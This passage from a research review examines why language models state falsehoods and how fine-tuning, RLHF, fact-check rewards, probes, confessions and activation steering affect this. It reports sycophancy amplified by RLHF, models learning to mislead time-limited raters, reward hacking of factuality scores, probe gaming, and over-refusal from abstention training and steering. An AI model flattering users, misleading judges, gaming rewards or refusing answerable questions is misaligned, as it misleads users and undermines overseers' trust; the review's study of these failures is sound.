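Both remedies also worked on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on old facts fell 7.4 percentage points from its peak, compared with 1.7 points with self-distillation and 0.9 points when only the attention layers were trained. Self-distillation didn't reduce the quality of the model's replies, as judged by another model, but training only the attention layers reduced it somewhat.

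Self-distillation was about as effective in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had to freeze more of these models, however, and train only one part of the attention block, because training the whole block still caused forgetting.

### Why new facts interfere with old ones

Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations for the forgetting. The model might learn a general habit of answering without knowing, new facts might use up limited storage, or new facts might interfere with old ones that have similar internal representations. To tell these apart, they invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some places had names built from pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

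The models learned both the realistic names and the random codes completely. With a million invented places, realistic names reduced accuracy on old facts by 39 percentage points, while random codes reduced it by no more than 4. A storage limit should have caused similar drops in accuracy for both. The researchers also tested names that were partly realistic and partly code. With 10,000 facts, the drop rose from 2.1 points for pure codes to 3.8, 7.2 and then 10.3 for the most realistic names.

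They explain this by treating the network as a memory in which each subject has a vector $k$, its "key", that retrieves an answer. Learning a new fact about subject $j$ changes the score of an answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by approximately

$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\, \langle u_y,\, u_{a} - \bar u\rangle\, \langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u_y$ and $u_a$ are the output vectors for $y$ and for the new fact's answer $a$, and $\bar u$ is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how much the two keys overlap. If the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, "Greece" also becomes more likely as an answer for Milan, because the two names have similar keys. A random code's key overlaps much less with Milan's.

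This is good evidence that interference causes most of the forgetting, but it addresses only part of Schulman's worry. He was concerned about questions the model could never answer, while Kaplan and colleagues tested questions it used to get right. Their models weren't trained to abstain, and the experiments didn't test whether they would invent an answer about an unfamiliar person. A model could keep every old fact and still guess when it doesn't know the answer. Self-distillation might preserve the guessing, because the teacher has just learned to answer every question.

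### Matching the answer to the model

Another approach changes the training answers so that the model practises expressing doubt about facts it lacks. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) ask the model each training question and compare its reply with the correct answer. They then train it on the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the two matched and "I am unsure" if they didn't. The model is therefore still trained on some answers it didn't give, which could cause the forgetting that Kaplan and colleagues found.

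Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" avoids this. Gekhman and colleagues tried it on a training set that was half known and half unknown. The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of 100 questions, that is about 36 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 41 abstentions, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong after ordinary fine-tuning. Relabelling therefore removed about 35 wrong answers but also about 7 right ones. Longer training also no longer lowered accuracy on the questions that the model answered.

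Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why this works. A model can't easily learn the right answer to each unfamiliar training question, but it can lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like. The best single response to all of them is

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_P \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

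where $s_i$ is the training answer to question $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would fall back on this response whenever a new question is unfamiliar. In one test with multiple-choice questions, the right answers to the unfamiliar training examples were always B or C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model moved towards an even split between B and C.

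The most useful comparison used trivia questions. One model was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and another was trained with the same number of "I don't know" answers placed at random. The first abstained more as questions became less familiar, while the second abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. So examples of abstention help only if they fall on questions the particular model can't answer, which means a developer can't expect one set of verified answers to suit every model.

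Long answers are harder to match because they mix known and unknown claims. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, check each claim in a training answer by asking the base model five questions about it, twice each. Another model then rewrites the answer without the claims that the base model can't recall consistently, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains. They used this method, called Recall Rewrite, on Qwen 3 4B and then asked for 500 short biographies:

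| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Low-confidence claims removed | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

By these figures, Recall Rewrite cut unsupported claims from about 9,000 to 2,000, but the model refused half the biographies and made half as many supported claims. The milder filter, from earlier work by other researchers, removes claims that the base model assigns a low probability. It left about 6,100 unsupported claims with almost no loss of supported ones, so some of the benefit doesn't depend on refusing. Becker and colleagues warn that one of their headline scores counts each refusal as fully supported, so its rise from 34 to 76 exaggerates the improvement.

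### Does learned abstention carry over to new subjects?

The evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues evaluated R-Tuning by training models on half the subjects in a dataset and testing them on the rest. The researchers scored how well each model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, with 100 as the best score. On questions about relations between things, R-Tuning raised a 13-billion-parameter model's score on new subjects from 64.1 to 77.3, but lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 78.1 to 74.6. Training on five datasets together gave more consistent gains, including on a sixth dataset that the models hadn't seen.

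R-Tuning also made models refuse 87% to 99% of questions with false or invented premises, compared with at most 35% for the other models. These rates don't show how often the models refused questions they could have answered.

Later work found that abstention can depend on narrow cues. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable. When the researchers removed this instruction from the test prompts, the model correctly declined none of the unanswerable questions. This model was trained with reinforcement learning, but one fine-tuned on examples could learn to rely on the same cue. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites other studies in which abstention learned from examples transferred poorly between subjects and weakened after further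 fine-tuning.

Refusing too much is the other common failure, as *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes in its review of these methods. One cause is that developers usually decide which questions get "I don't know" before training, but training changes what the model can answer. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on the questions it answered most correctly and confidently. The model then improved on 69% of the questions it had previously got right less than half the time. Labels fixed at the start would have taught it to refuse some questions it was becoming able to answer.

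Larger and newer models don't reliably admit when they lack an answer either. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. An older version of the game's wiki answers 700 of them, and the other 300 are about features added later. Larger models answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with how often a model admitted that it lacked an answer. When models had no wiki pages to consult, extended reasoning made 8 of 13 significantly less likely to admit this, and they more often claimed that the feature in the question didn't exist.

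### What this means for the three views

The evidence gives considerable support to the view that pretraining already teaches the model what is true. Models learned when to abstain from examples that contained no new facts, and they applied this to questions they hadn't seen. Models trained with randomly placed abstentions didn't, so the successful models must have used some signal of familiarity that they already had. But that signal is imperfect, as the overconfidence of Zucchet and colleagues' small models shows, and a few thousand examples don't reliably teach a model to use it on every subject.

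These experiments support the view that later training rewards guessing, but point to a cause unrelated to leaderboards. Imitating correct answers encourages guessing even if nobody scores the model, so penalizing wrong answers in benchmarks would help only if developers also changed their fine-tuning examples. Such penalties also wouldn't prevent a model from forgetting facts when it learns new ones. Kang and colleagues did find that rewards can control guessing, though. They used reinforcement learning that gave models 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. The models guessed on unfamiliar questions if abstaining also scored −3, and abstained if it scored 0.

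These results give less support to the view that pretraining itself must aim at truth, because changing the fine-tuning examples removed many false answers. In favor of that view, the resulting caution is often narrow or excessive, and adding facts late can damage knowledge learned earlier, although self-distillation prevented most of that damage without any change to pretraining. None of these experiments compared a model trained for truth from the start with one corrected later, so they can't show whether early training would make abstention more reliable.

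## Does feedback from people and models reward true answers?

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy answers that somebody else wrote. Training with feedback scores the model's own answers, so it can reward "I don't know" when the model has no better answer. But the score reflects truth only as far as the judge can recognise it. In RLHF, the judge during training is a second model that has learned to predict which answers people choose.

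### From comparisons to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning. They also ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers split the rankings into pairs and trained a reward model to give the higher-ranked answer in each pair a higher score.

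The reward model $r$ turns the difference between two rewards into a probability that people prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$:

$$\Pr(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

If two answers have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 50%. If the first answer's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 73%. Training lowers the average of $-\log$ of the probability assigned to the choices people made. The loss contains no term for truth, so an answer with an invented reference gets a high reward if people tend to choose such answers.

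People's choices are also noisy. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and the reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by contractors they hadn't been trained on. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user over truthfulness during training, then reversed the order for the final evaluation.

In the last step, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the average score. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this step:

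$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ gives the model's probabilities before this step, and $\pi$ gives them afterwards. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours high rewards.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Suppose that when users mention a mistaken belief in their questions, the model agrees with them 20% of the time and corrects them the rest of the time. When raters see one answer of each kind, they choose the agreeing one 55% of the time. The fitted reward is therefore higher for the agreeing answer by $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. By the formula above, each unit of $\beta$ multiplies the odds of agreement by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22.

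| Strength of training ($\beta$) | Agreement if 55% of choices favour agreeing | Agreement if 55% of choices favour correcting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 3% |
| 20 | 93% | Under 1% |

The same arithmetic applies to confident and hedged answers. If raters slightly prefer a definite date to "I'm not sure", strong training can nearly eliminate expressions of doubt. Training amplifies a slight preference for true answers just as quickly, so RLHF can remove a misconception that most raters recognise. If most raters share the misconception, RLHF can strengthen it instead.

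The example gives all agreeing answers the same reward. Shapira and colleagues show that when rewards vary, agreement can win most comparisons and still become less common after training. Suppose an agreeing answer beats nine ordinary corrections 60% of the time, but beats a tenth, excellent correction only 1% of the time. The average log-odds are about −0.09, so corrections have the higher average reward and light training makes agreement less common. Training also has little agreement to amplify if the model almost never agreed with the mistake before. These results assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, so they predict the direction of a change better than its size.

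### Where feedback reduced falsehoods

InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3 on both measures Ouyang and colleagues used. In tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the supplied text, it made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but the smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

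In its announcement of the model, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the company described RLHF as a way to "unlock" abilities GPT-3 already had. The training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining. This is close to the view that post-training only has to bring out what pretraining taught. OpenAI also gave separate results for the two stages of post-training:

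| Measure | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up information (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

Ouyang and colleagues pooled models of different sizes, which may be why they reported 21% rather than 17.2%. The whole fall in made-up information came from supervised fine-tuning, and RLHF then more than doubled the rate. On TruthfulQA, the gain came entirely from RLHF, possibly because raters can often recognise a popular myth when they read it, but have to check a summary against the original text to find an invented detail.

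GPT-4 showed a similar gain on misconceptions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA but improved greatly after RLHF. It learned to reject the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. It still answered "Presley" when asked for the surname of a rock singer named Elvis whose father was an actor (the answer is Perkins). OpenAI hadn't checked whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions, so some of the gain could be memorisation. On multiple-choice exam questions, the base and RLHF versions did equally well on average, which suggests that RLHF changed how the model answered more than what it knew.

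By contrast, Lin, Gao and colleagues report in their 2024 work on a method called FLAME that the usual combination of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning does not make models more accurate and often leads them to state more false facts. They trace the problem to both steps. One cause in supervised fine-tuning is training on facts that are new to the model, as in the experiments by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues.

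### What happened to calibration

RLHF made GPT-4 worse at judging its own answers, even as it resisted more misconceptions. OpenAI measured this on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by the model's confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

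Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $n$ is the total. The error was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training, so the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points.

That comparison covers one model from 2023 and doesn't separate fine-tuning from RLHF. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one trained further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Only the DPO version was badly miscalibrated. They attribute this to the DPO loss, which, unlike the cross-entropy loss used in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, is not a proper scoring rule.

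Supervised fine-tuning can also increase confidence. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from base models to released assistants. After post-training, the log-odds of the models' chosen answer over the runner-up were two to twenty times as large. In one family, they grew at every stage. Accuracy changed by only a few percentage points on three of the four tests. On MMLU, the released models typically gave their chosen answer a probability between 0.89 and 1.0, well above their accuracy.

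Some of this damage is reversible. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports experiments on Qwen3 models that had already been through reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning, partly on the models' own correct solutions, reduced the calibration error to 0.034. With more reinforcement learning instead, the error was 0.135, slightly lower than at the start, but only because the models got more questions right. The fine-tuned models' confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better. If a modest amount of training can restore calibration, reinforcement learning probably hadn't erased the information the models need for it.

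The overconfidence has several proposed causes. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) attributes it to "preference collapse", in which a model learns to favour one option too strongly and then does the same on factual questions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that reward models often score confident answers higher whether or not they are correct. The chat format may also contribute. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which assistants were significantly more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the user supplied it. These causes are compatible, but only the second comes directly from what people reward.

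### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users when it should correct them. The best-known account of its cause comes from Mrinank Sharma and colleagues in 2023. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises their work as showing that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs, and that training language models to satisfy models of those preferences sometimes favoured agreement over truth. The problem drew public attention in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much.

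Later work found a weaker preference for agreement than this account suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human choices. They used a language model to rate how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. On a sample that people had also labelled, its ratings matched the majority's 92% of the time.

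| Source of the choices | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the view that people simply reward flattery, since the preference for agreeable answers is often strongest where the user is right. But a weak preference can still matter. Leaving out ties, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. The first figure is higher than the 55% that strong training turned into near-constant agreement in the example above.

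The collections differ most when users are wrong. For false claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while the less agreeable answer led by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Shapira and colleagues suggest this may be because people who rate answers to their own questions share the mistake in the question, and so favour agreement more. Chatbot Arena's voters rate answers to their own questions, but the three collections differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test the idea.

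Shapira and colleagues tested the effect of training pressure more directly. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and produced 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the corrections a higher average score on most questions, but they gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40%. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Generating more replies to choose from made agreement with the wrong answer more common on the questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less common on the others.

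Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In the example with the 55% preference, a penalty of 0.2 would cancel the difference exactly and leave agreement at 20%. They prove that, in the ideal case, this is the smallest change that prevents training from increasing agreement, but they haven't trained a model with it. The penalty also requires a program that reliably detects agreement, and strong training may teach the model phrasings that the program misses.

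Training on preferences can't explain all sycophancy, because Yao and colleagues found some in base models, before any post-training. When a prompt contained somebody's wrong answer, these models moved towards it, and they moved further if the answer came from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong. Post-training mostly kept this ranking of sources.

The other behaviour is giving up a correct answer after the user objects. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers. Every assistant abandoned correct answers more often than its base model. The assistants gave up between 6% and 52% of even the answers they had held most firmly. When the user named a wrong alternative, they switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly.

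Supervised fine-tuning was enough to produce this behaviour. In the Tülu-3 models, the version with only supervised fine-tuning gave in most often, and preference training reduced the problem. In the OLMo-2 models, each stage made it worse. These results may not carry over to the leading assistants, because they cover multiple-choice questions and small models that answered without reasoning first. They suggest that the details of post-training matter more than whether it uses preferences.

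### Wrong answers that convince the judge

A wrong answer can also please raters who want the truth, if it looks right to them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and co-authors found that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing to people who had limited time to check them, but didn't make the model better at the tasks. A developer who measures only approval could therefore see an improvement even though accuracy hasn't changed.

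*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that what models asserted was less closely connected to what they appeared to represent as true after RLHF. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" to mean speech that is indifferent to whether it is true. This indifference differs from a mistake, because a mistaken model still asserts what it represents as true.

DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that this indifference follows from the design of RLHF. For example, when a model has no access to delivery records, raters may still prefer an answer that a parcel should arrive in three to five days to one that admits the date is unknown. DeVilling's conclusion that the reward gives a model no incentive at all to be truthful is too strong, because raters do reward true answers when they can recognize them, and RLHF roughly doubled InstructGPT's score on TruthfulQA.

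DeVilling's point about wording is more persuasive. Even if a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated, readers can't tell which answers are doubtful when every reply is a flat "The answer is X". Repairing a model's internal calibration after RLHF would not help these readers unless the model's wording also reflected its confidence.

### Replacing raters with fact checks

If people miss errors that take time to find, a program could look for them. Katherine Tian and colleagues tried this in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). They had a language model write several long answers to the same question, then split each answer into claims and scored the claims automatically. One version compared the claims with reference articles, and another used the model's own confidence in them. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. The trained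 models made fewer factual errors in biographies and medical answers, without anyone labeling the answers by hand.

The method that uses reference articles brings in evidence from outside the model. The confidence-based method can only make a model rely more on what it already represents as true. It may remove invented details, but it will also reinforce any misconception to which the model assigns high confidence.

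Later methods compute such scores during reinforcement learning, on answers the model has just written. This lets the model discover ways to raise the score that the designers didn't intend. If the reward is the share of claims that are correct, two easy ways are to say less and to drift towards safe facts that don't answer the question. Here are four invented answers to a request for a scientist's biography:

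| Answer | Right claims | Wrong claims | Share right | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full biography | 9 | 3 | 75% | 6 |
| Biography without its shakiest claims | 8 | 1 | 89% | 7 |
| Two safe sentences | 2 | 0 | 100% | 2 |
| General facts about the scientist's field | 8 | 0 | 100% | 8 |

Scoring answers by the share of their claims that are right gives the two least useful answers the highest scores. Subtracting wrong claims from right ones removes the very short answer's advantage, but the answer about the field still scores highest. To prevent that, the program has to count only claims that bear on the question, or a second judge has to compare the answer's helpfulness with that of the original model's answer. Both remedies bring back a judgment that the model can try to exploit.

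Supervised fine-tuning can have a similar effect. Becker and colleagues' strictest method led a model to refuse half of the requested biographies. Anyone evaluating a factuality reward therefore needs to know both how many correct, relevant claims the model still makes and what share of its claims are correct.

Language models can also judge general quality, and they may bring biases of their own. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model turn values such as empathy and social harmony into grading instructions, with one version emphasising each value and another playing it down. They then used the grades to train a small Llama model. After 1,000 steps, the version that emphasised the values led to 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. They had chosen these values because they were likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved agreement in both directions. Replacing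 human raters with a model therefore doesn't remove the pressure to agree, though the pressure was modest in this experiment.

### Rewarding internal signals and confessions

A developer can base the reward on the model's activations instead of a judgment of its text. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reported in 2026 that a reward based on probes of these activations reduced hallucinations in an open model. Running a probe on every claim takes little compute, and a probe can sometimes detect an error that a reader would miss. If a model has already learned in pretraining which of its claims are doubtful, a probe-based reward uses that information.

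Training changes the activations the probe reads, so a model could raise its reward by representing false claims in a way that the probe scores as true, instead of by making fewer of them. One safeguard is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the model, which processes the text but doesn't change during training. The model being trained then can't alter those activations directly, but it can still learn to write falsehoods that the probe scores as true.

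OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025) adds a second reward to the one for the answer. After answering, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. The second reward depends only on how honest this report is. Admitting a fault, such as guessing to earn a higher reward, doesn't reduce the reward for the answer.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 this way and found that it often reported faults that its answers had concealed. Training made the reports modestly more honest. The answers don't become more truthful, so users benefit only if somebody reads the reports or a program acts on them. Confessions also target honesty in the narrow sense, so a model that represents the myth about knuckle cracking as true would not report a fault when it repeats the myth.

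A grader also has to decide whether a confession is honest. It is fairly easy to check whether the model ran a test it said it had run, because the record of its actions shows this, but much harder to tell whether the model knew that a date was a guess.

### What can a judge learn from text alone?

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) use two proofs and an experiment to argue that judges who see only a model's text can't reliably tell honest answers from plausible inventions. If they are right, using more or better raters wouldn't make feedback a reliable way to teach truthfulness.

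Their first proof concerns a question such as what "Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study" concluded about mitochondrial decay. In one possible world the study exists, and the model should report its conclusion. In another it doesn't, and the model should abstain. Mason and Anand call a model honest if it does the right thing in each world with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. A model that sees only the question behaves the same way in both worlds, so it would need

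$$\Pr(\text{right answer}) + \Pr(\text{abstain}) \ge 2(1 - \varepsilon)$$

which is more than 1 if $\varepsilon$ is below one half. No such model exists.

The proof is valid, but its standard is stricter than truthfulness requires. It treats the model as fixed while the world changes, but a real model's weights depend on training text from its world, which may describe the study if it exists. The proof's definition of honesty also counts a model as dishonest if it abstains on any question that has an answer, even when it has no way of knowing that answer, so a person who truthfully said they had never heard of Dr. Yamamoto would count as dishonest.

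The second proof, which is more relevant to feedback, assumes that the model can look things up and that the judge can do only a limited amount of checking. If a plausible invention takes more checking than that, the judge sees the same text in both worlds and gives the same reward. Training then can't teach the model to answer in one world and abstain in the other. Adding judges doesn't help if each sees only what the previous one passed on.

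This weakness is real, since invented references, for example, are easy to write and slow to check. But the conclusion assumes that the model learns about each question separately. Kang and colleagues rewarded models on questions whose answers they could check, and the models learned to abstain on new, unfamiliar questions. A judge can do the same by thoroughly checking a small random sample of answers. Mason and Anand write that their proof does not cover labelling during training, where people can spend longer on each example, although their abstract says that the result holds for RLHF.

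Mason and Anand's experiment shows that text carries some information about whether an answer is correct. They asked four open models 200 questions, half of them answerable and half designed to provoke inventions. The models tended to report more confidence in inventions than in correct answers. When a correct answer was paired with an invention, stated confidence scored between 0.28 and 0.36 at picking out the correct one, where guessing would score 0.5. A judge who trusted the less confident answer in each pair would therefore score between 0.64 and 0.72, at least until training against that judge taught the models to sound less confident.

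Mason and Anand recommend that judges also see the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy scored 0.757, compared with 0.63 for the length of the answer and at most 0.70 for combinations of text features. They then simulated a system that checks the most suspicious 30% of answers and replaces inventions with abstentions:

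| How the system chooses which answers to check | Share of questions handled correctly |
|---|---|
| No checking | 75.8% |
| Length of the answer | 87.6% |
| Entropy | 90.2% |
| Entropy, with a search for cited sources | 91.8% |

Most of the improvement came from checking at all, since choosing what to check by length gave more than four fifths of the gain from choosing by entropy. Entropy also failed on citations, where models were more certain of invented references than of real ones. Searching for sources helped there because it brought in outside evidence.

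Mason and Anand argue that entropy is harder to fake than text, because under ordinary training a model can't change it without affecting whether its answers are correct. Evidence on calibration counts against this, since post-training made the models that Yao and colleagues tested much more certain of their answers while barely changing accuracy on most tests, even though nobody was trying to fool a judge. If a developer made entropy part of the reward, training would directly reward a model for changing it. Mason and Anand leave open whether entropy would still be a useful signal after that kind of training.

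## Can changing a model's activations correct false answers?

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it generates text. If a model has stored the right answer but usually gives a wrong one, steering might make it give the right one. Steering is therefore a fairly direct test of the view that pretraining already teaches a model what is true.

### How Inference-Time Intervention works

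*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method, usually called ITI. The experiments mainly used LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta. On TruthfulQA, a probe was about 40 percentage points more accurate at telling true answers from false ones than the model was at answering the questions. The comparison favours the probe, which would get about half right by guessing, but it suggested that the model's activations contained information that its answers didn't reflect.

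ITI acts on attention heads, the separate units within each attention layer. It has four steps:

1. Collect activations. The researchers paired TruthfulQA questions with true and false answers, 5,918 pairs in all. They ran each pair through the model and recorded every head's output at the last token.
2. Choose heads. They trained a probe on each head and ranked the heads by accuracy on pairs held back from training. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3%. They kept the top 48.
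3. Find a direction. For each chosen head, they subtracted the average output for false answers from the average for true ones.
4. Add the vector. Each time the model generates a token, they add a multiple of this difference to the head's output.

As a formula, leaving out the layer's other components:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_l^h\big(z_l^h + \alpha\,\sigma_l^h\,\theta_l^h\big)$$

Here $x_l$ is the activation vector that enters layer $l$, $z_l^h$ is the normal output of head $h$, and $Q_l^h$ converts that output back to the size of $x_l$. The direction $\theta_l^h$ is zero for all heads outside the chosen 48. The standard deviation of the head's outputs along this direction is $\sigma_l^h$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Li and colleagues chose $\alpha = 15$ after trying a range of values.

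A developer can switch the vector off or change its strength at any time. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) lists this as an advantage of steering over fine-tuning. Because ITI adds the same vector at every step, a developer can also store it permanently in the model's weights.

It isn't obvious why adding a fixed vector should help. If a probe scores activations $h$ as $w \cdot h + b$, adding a vector $v$ changes the score by $w \cdot v$. This change is the same whether the model is about to give a true answer or a false one, so adding the vector doesn't directly distinguish between them. It may instead make later layers behave as they do when a text is accurate. This would fit Ravfogel and colleagues' finding that pushing activations along the truth direction partly undid the effect of false sentences earlier in the text.

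### Gains on TruthfulQA and what they cost

Li and colleagues tested ITI on LLaMA-7B and on two versions of it fine-tuned to follow instructions, Alpaca and Vicuna. They took the directions from half of the questions and tested them on the other half. The combined score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so the two scores they reported imply the share of informative answers:

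| Model | Truthful answers | Informative answers | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 32% → 45% | 97% → 94% | 30.5 → 42.3 |
| Alpaca | 33% → 67% | 99% → 98% | 32.5 → 65.1 |
| Vicuna | 56% → 89% | 93% → 84% | 51.5 → 74.0 |

Alpaca's truthfulness score doubled with almost no loss of informative answers. Vicuna lost more informative answers because some of its truthful answers were refusals. LLaMA-7B answered "I have no comment" more often as the researchers strengthened the intervention. Refusals count as truthful, so a strong enough intervention can raise the truthfulness score while making the model useless. The combined score for truthfulness and informativeness rose with the intervention's strength at first and then fell.

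This problem can be severe in other models. *IDEEA* (2026) reports that ITI can reduce a model's answers to refusals. *REAL* (2025) proposes a better way to choose heads and tests it on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Compared with the heads ITI normally picks, the new selection raised informative answers from 6% to 28% and truthful answers from 55% to 78%, so part of the problem comes from which heads the vector is added to.

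Steering can also damage unrelated abilities. ITI made all three models worse at predicting ordinary web text. *Steering by Influence* (2026) found that one of its methods often scored well on truthfulness while greatly reducing general knowledge and fluency, though another largely avoided this.

Putting examples in the prompt, a much simpler method, worked better than ITI in one of Li and colleagues' comparisons. With examples from 5% of the TruthfulQA questions, LLaMA-7B got a combined score of 43.5 using ITI, 49.5 using examples in the prompt, and 51.4 using both. Adding ITI to the prompt examples helped, but most of the improvement was possible without changing the activations.

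### Does a truth direction work on other questions?

A direction from TruthfulQA might only teach a model to avoid popular myths, or to be wary of questions that sound like traps. Li and colleagues therefore tried the same directions, at the same strength, on other tests. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on trivia. Accuracy on these two tests measured how often the model gave the true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one written by GPT-4. The gains therefore show that steering helped the model rank given answers, which is easier than writing the right one.

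Later methods have transferred too. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes a method trained only on TruthfulQA. It improved truthfulness there and largely preserved accuracy on Natural Questions and trivia, while some rival methods lost accuracy. The method in *IDEEA* chooses a separate direction for each input. Across six open models, it improved the combined TruthfulQA score about twice as much as the best competing method, though the test used new questions from the same benchmark.

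*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that an activation direction found on one dataset can make a model give its stored answers more often on others. Each prompt included a document that contradicted the stored answer, meaning the one the model learned in training. When the researchers applied the direction unchanged to four other datasets, Mistral-7B gave its stored answer more often on all four. The rate rose from 32.4% to 45.5% on one and from 3.4% to 21.4% on another.

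Pushing the activations the opposite way made the model follow the document more often. So this direction controls which source the model uses, and the stored answer is the wrong choice if the document reports a recent change. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, Huang (2026) also argues that steering can change which answer a model expresses but doesn't show which source to trust.

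### Seven models and no corrections

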